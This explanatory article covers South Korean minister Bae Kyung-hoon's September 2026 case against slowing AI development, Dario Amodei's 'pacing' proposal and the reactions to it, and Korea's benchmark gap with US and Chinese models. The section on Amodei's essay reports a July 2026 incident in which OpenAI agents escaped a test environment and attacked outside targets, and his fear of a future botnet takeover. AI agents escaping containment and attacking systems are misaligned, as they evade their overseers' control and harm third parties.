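# South Korea's science minister on why the country cannot afford to slow AI development (September 2026)

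## What call to slow AI was the minister answering?

On 16 September 2026 Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, wrote on social media that his country had no room to slow down in artificial intelligence (AI). He was answering the heads of the leading American AI companies, who had called four days earlier for slower development of the most capable models.

In the technology outlet ZDNet Korea, *배경훈 부총리 "대한민국 AI 시계 늦추지 않겠다"…'속도책임' 제시* (김, 2026) described Bae's post as a response to growing talk in the global industry of speed control (*sokdo jojeol*), meaning slowing or regulating the pace of AI development. On the news site iNews24, *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'* (안, 2026) attributed that talk to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the passages that 안 quoted, Bae named nobody and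 referred only to recent opinions in favour of adjusting the speed.

### The terms of the debate

The models at issue are general-purpose programs that write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own as "agents". Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by training the model on very large amounts of data. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Four American companies lead the field: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes GPT; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Musk heads. Chinese companies also build powerful models, which are often cheaper to use and, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated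 Press story, just as capable by some measures.

A developer can keep a model's trained parameters secret and sell access to the model, or publish them so that others can run and adapt it. A model with published parameters is called open-weight. The developer cannot take the parameters back once others have copied them, which complicates any agreement about the pace of AI development.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can spare a company that is behind some of the work of catching up. A few days before the call to slow down, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and, according to ABC News, said that many AI companies use the technique.

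Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. People use the phrase for different stages of the process. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the end point, where models build their successors without needing human adjustments. Amodei applies the term to something already happening inside AI companies, where models speed up the research that leads to the next model. One can accept Amodei's description without believing that the end point Martin describes is close.

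### Bae and his office

Before entering government, Bae ran LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the LG conglomerate, where he worked on Exaone, LG's family of large language models. When he took over the Ministry of Science and ICT in July 2025, he promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea’s new Science Minister pledges AI-led national transformation*. He tied the promise to a goal of raising the country's potential growth rate, the pace it can sustain over time, to 3 per cent. He later also became deputy prime minister.

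Bae's ministry oversees AI, research funding, telecommunications, the postal service and cybersecurity, so he is responsible for both the growth of Korean AI and a good part of its security. The government's National AI Strategy Committee sets and coordinates national AI policy. According to Digital Today, three officials directed that policy together until the spring of 2026: the president's senior secretary for AI, who set the agenda; the committee's standing vice chair, who turned it into plans for the whole government; and Bae, whose ministry held the budgets and ran the projects. Then the other two left to run for election, and Bae temporarily took on the vice chair's duties. The committee had just reviewed its action plan and found 288 of 326 tasks on schedule.

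Korean debate had focused on whether the country would join Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could secure their own software. Bae had already complained by then that people asked only about joining. He said they should be asking whether Korea could build a model at the level of Mythos.

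The top-three goal belongs to President Lee Jae-myung's government as a whole. On 16 July 2026, exactly two months before Bae's post, Lee told the science ministry and other agencies at a policy briefing that South Korea must go from outstanding follower to leader. He ranked AI with fire and electricity. According to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), he added that a small step ahead or behind might not look like much, but that even a slight lead gives a country choices. Bae answered to Lee and had made the same promise on taking office, so he had little political room to endorse a slowdown in September.

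### Amodei's essay of 12 September

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026), the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The week before, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, the head of the company's alignment science work, had echoed the warning. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.)

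He gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. He also wrote that, if left unchecked, this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

Amodei's second reason was an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. He granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same disposition and greater ability could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period begins in March 2027, and the forecast depends on how fast capabilities grow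 and how little alignment improves meanwhile. He also refused to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Slowing down helps only if the extra time can be put to use. Amodei thought a pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so there was little to learn from them about the dangers of later ones. He now considers current models a rich source of evidence about how training goes wrong. In his view, spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

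This policy, called pacing, would slow the growth of frontier models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei said companies would keep training models and making technical progress. They would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), another Associated Press story, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
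2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so this step needs help from governments. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. For the last he drew a comparison with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent.

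Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Most of the slowing would happen in the second and third steps, which need others to agree. Bae was therefore answering a proposal, and no company had yet agreed to a particular speed. The proposal places duties on companies that build frontier models and on the governments that deal with them. The government of a country still trying to produce such a company would be involved mainly as one of the "other democratic governments".

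Amodei also wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian rivals limits how much democracies can slow AI development, in a passage that Berkowitz (2026) quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* for the news site Axios. If the Americans slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Bae's refusal to slow down rests on a similar calculation, but South Korea has no lead.

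Amodei returned to the subject two months later, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation.

### The first answers

The other company heads replied within hours. According to Berkowitz's timeline, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, and Musk declared "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was more guarded in his endorsement at 7 p.m. He said the direction was right but the details needed work.

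Altman went furthest in practical terms. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and he did not think the companies had to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Berkowitz said it remained to be seen whether the four even agreed on what "slow" meant.

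Martin doubts that they will slow down much. He describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better if all held back but fears that the others will take advantage if it holds back alone. The stock market adds to the pressure, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the essay appeared. If he is right, an outside check on what rivals are doing matters more than any leader's sincerity. That is a reason to take the embedded evaluators seriously, even though they do not slow development by themselves.

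President Donald Trump rejected the call. On Sunday 13 September he spoke of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, NPR, 2026). He also said that the United States was ahead of China and that whoever won AI would win. By Monday he was calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In one of the posts collected in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him that there was too much alarm. In Congress, some members were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems, which goes well beyond anything Amodei proposed.

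Chinese officials objected to the terms of the offer. Amodei had asked Washington to keep withholding advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported criticism from several Chinese researchers, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety would consist of while the United States restricts China's access to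 computing power. Amodei's proposal cannot easily avoid this problem, because the chip restrictions protect the lead that is supposed to make slowing down safe.

On 16 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed pacing in her annual State of the Union address. She said the European Union would bring the AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observed that Europe had already put much of what Amodei was asking for into law in August 2025, and that he did not mention it.

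Bae was not replying to von der Leyen, who spoke on the same day as his post. iNews24 reported the post at 2:21 p.m. Seoul time, more than two hours before Euronews published *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). On speed, his position was closer to Trump's than to the Commission's. Unlike Trump, he accepted that the risks deserved serious thought, and he promised safeguards to match the pace of development.

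### Do the leaders gain from a slowdown?

Critics from opposite political sides were suspicious of the companies' motives. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know that the call was either an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either.

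Dave Karpf (2026) made the case at greater length in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and his version is harder to dismiss because he believes that Amodei means what he says. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares. He argued that the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, since they would require its competitors to do the testing it already does. Karpf also disputed the comparison with banking. Supervisors work inside banks because the state requires it and backs them with heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, work at its desks and earn a fraction of its salaries will, he argued, sooner or later apply for jobs there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to check Enron.

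Amodei had expected this kind of criticism. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation for years despite accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put caution before speed and profit. His better reply is the commitment to admit evaluators without waiting for rivals. This is roughly the voluntary act Sacks demanded, though it covers inspection and not slower development. It also leaves open Karpf's objection about who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them. Amodei wants governments to make the arrangement compulsory, which would partly address this objection, and a law could settle the rest.

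Trump accused the same executives of the reverse, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. The two accusations cannot both be right, and there is evidence against the simple form of each. OpenAI put off a share sale, and Altman spoke openly of pacing as a sacrifice worth making. But Amodei assured his readers that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant to reassure Americans, but the government in Seoul had promised its voters a place among the top three, and for it this meant a slowdown that would leave the leaders where they were.

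## What did Bae write, and what does "speed responsibility" mean?

Bae stated his argument in the title of his post, "What AI needs is not speed control but speed responsibility". Korean reporters quoted parts of the text. The longest continuous passage appeared in Chinese, in *AI发展“减速”呼声渐起*, a report by 赵 (2026) for the financial news agency Cailianshe. Together, these reports show his reasoning.

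### The post from start to finish

Bae opened by observing that this was not the first debate about the speed of AI development. He granted that some problems needed serious thought and preparation: the huge investment race among the leading companies, obtaining and using data, the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI (roughly, systems whose errors could do people serious harm), and the differing views on distillation, on which he took no side. In the passages that reporters quoted, he did not mention AI systems escaping human control or helping to build their own successors, the two developments that had led Amodei to call for a slowdown. The phrase "unpredictable risks" could cover both.

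Bae then wrote, in the line that made the headlines, that it was clear from South Korea's standpoint that "we have no room to slow down AI now."

Bae wanted a wider range of models as well as faster progress. He wrote that South Korea had to move beyond foundation models that work mainly with text, to vision-language models, which also interpret images, and vision-language-action models, which turn visual input into movement, as robots must. In 赵's translation, these models would "see, understand and act" on industrial sites. Bae also wrote that the country had to prepare for AI in every industry and in daily life.

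Bae then discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. He wrote that the gap between countries with frontier models close to AGI and countries without them would be more than technical, and that it could affect industry, the economy, national security and future competitiveness.

Bae's central distinction was between a country already ahead adjusting its speed and a country lowering its speed when it must catch up and create new markets at the same time. He called the second "an entirely different matter". In the *Electronic Times*, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026) interprets the leading country as the United States, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which some people call the first AGI.

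Bae wrote that he did not want speed regardless of the consequences, and that the faster AI develops, the faster the country must secure safety and trust. He asked for technical and institutional safeguards in four areas: deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), cybersecurity, the protection of personal information, and changes to jobs. "Speed is competitiveness and safety is sustainability," he wrote, arguing that Korea did not have to choose between them. He wanted it to move boldly in research and industrial use while keeping effective safeguards against the risks.

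Towards the end of the post, Bae promised to continue the institutional preparations for the AI Basic Act, the foundation model project, a free public AI service called "AI for All" and a model specialised in security, and then to prepare a project to build a Korean frontier model. He said he would soon explain the next stage of the foundation model project and the direction of the frontier work. He closed by promising not to slow South Korea's AI clock and to go "faster, but more safely". Four of the five items on his list are things to build, and only the work on the AI Basic Act is regulation, although the security model may also serve as a safeguard.

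### The Korean terms and their translations

*Sokdo* means speed, and *jojeol* means adjusting or regulating, whether upwards or downwards. The English phrase "speed control" suggests a government-imposed limit, which the Korean does not require. A column in the *Electronic Times*, *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), used the same Korean term to translate the title of Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so to a Korean reader Bae's title contradicted Amodei's almost word for word.

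*Chaegim* means responsibility, both as a duty and as answering for what happens. Korean can join two nouns without a connecting word, so the grammar of *sokdo chaegim* does not show how speed and responsibility are related. 박 understood it as a resolve to make AI safe and reliable enough to answer for its rapid development. 안, writing for iNews24, described it as developing and using AI quickly while putting matching safeguards in place. 赵 translated it as "being responsible for speed".

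These readings differ when safeguards fall behind development. On 박's reading, a developer who cannot vouch for a system's safety is no longer justified in going fast, while on 안's, development continues and the government owes the public quicker work on safeguards. The post fits 안's reading better, because Bae ruled out slowing down before he turned to safety. However, his image of a working brake supports 박's reading, since a brake is meant to reduce speed.

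Foreign reports changed the wording in several places. IT Home's *韩国副总理裴庆勋* (2026) is a Chinese version of a Bloomberg report. 凤凰网's *韩国副总理：不能放缓AI发展 将尽全力推进AI技术* (2026) is probably also based on English coverage, since it gives Bae's name in Latin letters. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae* relayed reporting by the South Korean news agency Yonhap in Turkish.

| Korean wording, in close English | Wording in foreign reports |
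|---|---|
| "will not slow South Korea's AI clock" | will not let the clock go backwards (凤凰网, IT Home) |
| "no room to slow down" | "no luxury" of slowing (Anadolu Ajansı); cannot bear the cost of slowing (IT Home) |
| the leader "adjusts" its speed, the follower "lowers" its own | the leader chooses to slow down, the follower is still catching up (凤凰网, IT Home) |
| going faster does not mean ignoring safety | a call for caution about "unlimited acceleration" (Anadolu Ajansı) |

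The clearest error concerns the clock. Bae used the same verb, *neutchuda*, for the clock as for "no room to slow down". With a clock, it can also mean setting the hands back, which may explain the mistake. The difference matters because Bae was refusing Amodei's request for slower progress, and nobody had asked South Korea to go backwards.

"Cannot bear the cost" is also stronger than the Korean. *Yeoyu* means slack or leeway, so Bae was saying that the country had no time to spare, but the translation turns this into a claim about the consequences of delay. 凤凰网 also reported him as saying that Korea must press on "without hesitation or delay", a phrase that does not appear in the Korean quotations and makes him sound less concerned about safety than he was.

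赵 and IT Home both placed Bae close to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and opposite Amodei. The comparison is fair on speed, but both reports say the Zuckerberg and Huang camp thinks careful companies need no further laws or regulation, whereas Bae asked for institutional safeguards and promised to keep preparing for the AI Basic Act. 박 concluded more narrowly that the official in charge of carrying out AI policy had now made acceleration his formal position.

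### Facts, forecasts and promises

Bae made few claims of fact. He was right that the debate was not new, since people had proposed a pause in 2023. He also said South Korea was still catching up, but in the quoted passages he did not say how far behind it was. His claim that there was "no room to slow down" is a judgement. It depends on what the country would lose from a delay and what harm the delay might prevent, and he did not estimate either.

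The passage about AGI is a forecast, and Bae worded it with some care. He said flatly that the gap between countries would not stop at technology, but wrote only that it "could" be connected with the economy and national security. Much of the post's urgency comes from the second, more cautious claim. Accepting that claim as a possibility still leaves open how likely it is, and whether a country needs to build a near-AGI model itself or only have access to one.

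Bae wrote that the government *will* prepare its programmes, but that Korea *must* have safeguards against deepfakes, cyberattacks, privacy violations and job losses. In the quoted passages, he gave no bill, budget or deadline for any of these safeguards, and no dates for the programmes. His promise to announce the next stage "soon" was the easiest to check.

### When would the brake come on?

Bae named no level of capability, test result or type of accident that would oblige a Korean developer to wait. He also gave no way to compare the speed of development with the speed of the safeguards. Test scores and chip purchases can be used to measure AI development, but there is no similar measure for progress on privacy rules or help for displaced workers. Without one, ministers and critics could always disagree about whether the safeguards were keeping pace.

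Bae also did not say who would apply the brakes. If his own ministry did, it would often have to restrain projects it was funding. According to ZDNet Korea, Kim Dong-hwan, the head of the AI company 42Maru, called for a stronger role for the AI Safety Institute, the public body that tests models and studies their risks, and for a public debate to reach agreement on safety rules. Kim mainly wanted Korea to help write international standards, but a stronger institute might also do some of the checking within Korea.

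Bae wanted to accelerate both research and industrial use. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the company ThinkforBL, would let research continue but have society decide how far to use the results, under standards that fit the level of risk. This would give "speed responsibility" a definite meaning, and it suits the four areas Bae named, where most of the harm comes from AI that people are already using. It would do less to address Amodei's fear, because the July attack by OpenAI's agents began during testing, and rules on how society uses finished products would have come too late to stop it.

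It would be unfair to expect a social media post to have the detail of a regulation, and Bae's ministry could fill in the details later. Amodei's essay did not set a numerical speed limit either, though it did say who should do the checking and where they should be placed. On 1 October the National AI Strategy Committee also rejected speed control and proposed speeding up verification and control even more, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*.

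In late November, Bae was still describing the safeguards as future plans. 연 (2026), in *배경훈 "AI 자율 행동 확산...종합 대응 마련할 것"*, quoted him on the 25th as saying that Korea should become competitive in every field of AI and build up working examples. "On this basis", he said, he would create a comprehensive response to social concerns and threats. That puts competitiveness before the response, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that the two would advance at the same speed.

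### What was new in September

Much of the post repeated what Bae had already said. In October 2025 he visited the AI Safety Institute to discuss deepfakes and AI agents, and The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Visits AI Safety Research Institute* reported a plan for a national AI safety ecosystem before the end of that year. He had also voiced concern about work in May 2026, after a labour dispute nearly shut down Samsung Electronics. He warned then that more such conflicts would follow and that the wealth from AI must benefit the wider public, according to The Next Web's *South Korea’s deputy PM says AI wealth must benefit the public*.

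Bae had already set out the frontier ambition before September. The Investor reported that, at a press conference marking the government's first year in office, he said the time had come for Korea to try to build models that match those of the United States and China. Until then, its strategy had leaned towards chips, manufacturing and AI for physical machines. He also called home-grown AI essential for cybersecurity, so he was already treating capability as a form of protection. This helps explain why a security model appeared on a list of things to build in September.

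His statements over the summer dealt mostly with access and readiness. On 2 July he wrote that infrastructure alone would not make Korea an AI power, and that the country needed an "AI basic society" in which everyone shares the benefits (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “모두의 AI로 'AI 강국' 실현”…토큰·수익 환원 제안*). On 27 August he called the age of AGI a future already on its way and urged the country to prepare its institutions quickly, along with its technology and infrastructure (남, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AGI 시대는 예정된 미래"…기술·인프라·제도 준비 서둘러야*). On 4 September he told the companies building AI for All that the public must be able to use it without worry, and that it would fail unless it clearly differed from foreign services (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패*).

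Bae's argument against slowing down was new. He rejected Amodei's essay by contrasting leaders with followers, and he gave his alternative a name. He also presented Korea's position differently. On 26 August, after the testing company Artificial Analysis had ranked the country a "clear third" in AI, he wrote that Korea was "now competing properly with the world", though it could not yet be satisfied with third place. Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status* mentions neither a slowdown nor safeguards in its account of that statement. Three weeks later he described Korea as having no time to lose, which is consistent with his August statement if third place is far behind second.

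## How far behind the leading AI countries is South Korea?

South Korea was far behind the United States and China. At the start of September 2026, two weeks before Bae's post, the best American model scored 66 on a widely used independent index of AI ability, the best Chinese model 60 and the best Korean model 47. The government had just dropped the top Korean model's developer from the foundation model project. The three teams still in the project, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, scored 42, 35 and 31. South Korea still had a fair claim to third place in the world, because no country except the United States and China had as many competitive models.

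### What third place means

Part of the claim comes from a count of "notable" models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, listed 50 such models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Bae's ministry then asked Stanford to recheck the Korean figure, and announced on 23 April that it would rise to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. Bae has since used the higher number, and The Investor quoted him comparing it with a single Korean model for 2024.

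The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, looking for advances on the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations. Stanford HAI warns that the result is not a census. A model belongs to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so two countries can both count the same model. Every model on the list counts equally, regardless of how capable it is.

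The method counts large models, which helped South Korea in 2025 because its government was paying five teams to build them from scratch. Five of the country's eight models were entries in this foundation model project, including one from Naver, Korea's biggest internet company, that the government disqualified. OpenAI alone had 19 notable models that year.

South Korea's eight models placed it third among the countries Stanford listed, but they amount to 16 per cent of the American total and 27 per cent of the Chinese total. It would still have come third with two models, because the countries below it had one each.

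The "clear third" verdict from Artificial Analysis, which Bae welcomed on 26 August, also reflected breadth. According to Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026), whose title uses the Korean nickname for the foundation model project, South Korea earned the verdict by having several competitive developers, and no Korean model had overtaken the leading American or Chinese ones. Four Korean companies had models scoring 30 or more. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reported that Ha Jung-woo, formerly the president's senior secretary for AI, went further and said Korea had passed the United States to take second place in open-weight models. His claim was defensible only because the strongest American models are closed.

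### The gap in test scores

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests and combines the results into one number, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* describes the version used in August, which had nine tests covering areas including software work, scientific reasoning, banking tasks and long documents. One of the tests penalised models for making up an answer when they did not know it. The scores below are all from before 4 September, when the company made the index harder.

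| Model | Developer | Score | Points behind best US model | Points behind best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic (US) | 66 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 60 | 6 | – |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies (Korea) | 47 | 19 | 13 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage (Korea) | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom (Korea) | 35 | 31 | 25 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research (Korea) | 31 | 35 | 29 |

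The American figure comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which called it the highest score it had measured. Solar Pro 4 is a closed commercial product, and Upstage entered a different, open-weight model in the government's competition. That model scored 37, according to *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (Kim, 2026).

The Korean models also trailed China's smaller ones. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was astonished by a model in the Chinese Qwen family that scored 52 with only 27 billion parameters. LG's model has 750 billion. When Bae spoke that month of the distance to the frontier, Korean reporting measured it by parameter count, giving 300 to 750 billion for the Korean models and several trillion for the American ones. Size is a poor guide to performance here, because the largest of the four Korean models scored lowest and the smallest of the open models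 entered in the competition was not the weakest.

The gap is harder to measure in months. Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4 vs. o3* lists an estimated score of 31 for OpenAI's o3, the same as LG's new model. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, when it was at the frontier according to Epoch AI, and LG's model matched its score in August 2026. By this measure, LG was about 16 months behind. Upstage and SK Telecom had passed o3's score, so their lag was shorter. The comparison relies on one estimated score, and models with the same score can have quite different strengths, so it is safer to say that LG was over a year behind than to give an exact figure.

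Some of the Korean teams were improving quickly. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42, up from 14 for the company's previous flagship, which it replaced after about four months. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) attributed the gain mostly to better performance on long documents and multi-step tasks. The success rate on a test of command-line tasks rose from 12 to 57 per cent. The new model still answered 19 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, but it now declined to answer most of those it did not know.

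LG's newer model improved on the first K-EXAONE, even though its published score was one point lower. In January, The Korea Times (2026) reported that the first K-EXAONE had scored 32, making it the best Korean model and seventh among open-weight models worldwide. Its successor scored 31 in August, but Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between. The first K-EXAONE scored 22 on the August version, so LG had gained nine points on the same tests.

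The tests changed again in the autumn, and the Korean scores fell steeply. Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4* gives Upstage's model 14 points, against a median of 21 for models at a similar price. Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2* gives SK Telecom's model 9, against a median of 23 for large open-weight models. *K-EXAONE 2.0*, a page from Opper, which sells access to models, gives LG's model 7.6. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 50 after an update, about 36 points above Upstage's model, though the gap is approximate because the two scores are perhaps from slightly different versions of the index. Raschka (2026) recorded a score of 26.0 for Large 4, from the French company Mistral, on 2 November. All three teams still in the Korean project were therefore behind a French model by then, and "clear third" may already be out of date as a description of quality.

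LG's individual results help to explain the drop. Its model scored 83 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but completed none of the tasks in the newest command-line test and 1 per cent of those in a demanding software test. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from the index because too many models had mastered it. Including such questions had made the weaker models look closer to the leaders than they were at long practical tasks.

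Raschka points out that the latest version of the index consists mainly of English text, so a model that excels in Korean gets little credit for it. SK Telecom says its model performs on a par with Qwen and DeepSeek, and beats Chinese models in mathematics and Korean (Yun, 2026, *SKT’s A.X K2 Outperforms Chinese Models in Math and Korean*). That could be true on the tests the company chose and still be consistent with a gap of 17 or 18 points on the index behind the best DeepSeek and Qwen models in August. A Korean hospital or ministry might reasonably prefer the local model, but Bae's forecast was about models close to AGI, for which the general score is more relevant.

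User ratings show much the same pattern. According to Stanford HAI, four American companies and two Chinese ones made up the top tier in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

### Chips, money and people

Training a model takes a great many specialised chips. Analysts often count them in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip, and Stanford HAI put the world's total for AI at 17.1 million. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an article for the investor newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that the Korean government rented about 3,000 from SK Telecom and Naver for the first round of the foundation model project and shared them among the other three teams. That is roughly one chip in every 5,700. The figure covers only the government's help, leaving out the two companies' own chips and everything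 else in the country. Bae called the infrastructure available to the teams "far from enough" to challenge frontier models.

In July, Korean companies announced plans for $919 billion of data centres, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035. Kan and colleagues think the schedule is achievable, but expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. Data centres in Korea will help Korean developers catch up only if those developers can afford to use them. Most of the chips will also come from abroad, because Korean companies are strong in memory but do not yet make AI processors that can compete with Nvidia's.

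The whole foundation model project has a budget of about $350 million. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in its first funding round. Bae said at his press conference on the government's first year in office that the government's entire AI budget was about as much as a single big American technology company invests, according to The Investor.

Money explains less than one might expect, though. Motif has fewer than 30 employees, had raised $17 million and trained its model on 768 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. The model still beat the best open-weight models from Thinking Machines and Nvidia. A small team can evidently reach 47 points cheaply, but that doesn't mean the same team could reach 66 cheaply, because nobody at the frontier has done so on such a budget.

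Data on talent are more limited. Stanford HAI found that the United States still has the most AI researchers and developers, though far fewer were moving there than in 2017, and that Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. The Korea Times (2026) reported that South Korea leads the world in AI patents per head, with 14.31 for every 100,000 people against 6.95 in China and 4.68 in the United States. Given the countries' populations, South Korea's total is somewhat over 7,000 patents, less than half the American number and under a tenth of the Chinese. Patents are also weak evidence of an ability to train large models, because companies tend to keep that knowledge secret. It may be more telling that the government offered each team in the foundation model project about $1.4 million to recruit people from overseas, and only Upstage accepted.

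### A tournament for a Korean model

The government launched the foundation model project in June 2025 to produce a model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign laboratory. It set a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Because chips were scarce, it held a tournament rather than dividing them among all applicants or picking one company at the start. About every six months, judges would remove the weakest team and give its share of chips, data and money to the others. The original plan was to cut the field from five teams to four, then three, and to name two winners at the end of 2026.

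Fifteen consortia applied, and ten passed a document review. In August 2025 the government chose five: Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, the AI arm of the games company NCSoft. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging service, was not chosen. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, lists Kakao, Naver and Motif among the prominent developers rejected during the selection process.

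Test results counted for 40 of the 100 marks, a review by experts for 35 and trials by users for 25. In the first round, which ended in January 2026, LG came first in 10 of the 13 tests. NC AI finished last and was eliminated. That should have left four teams, but the government disqualified Naver.

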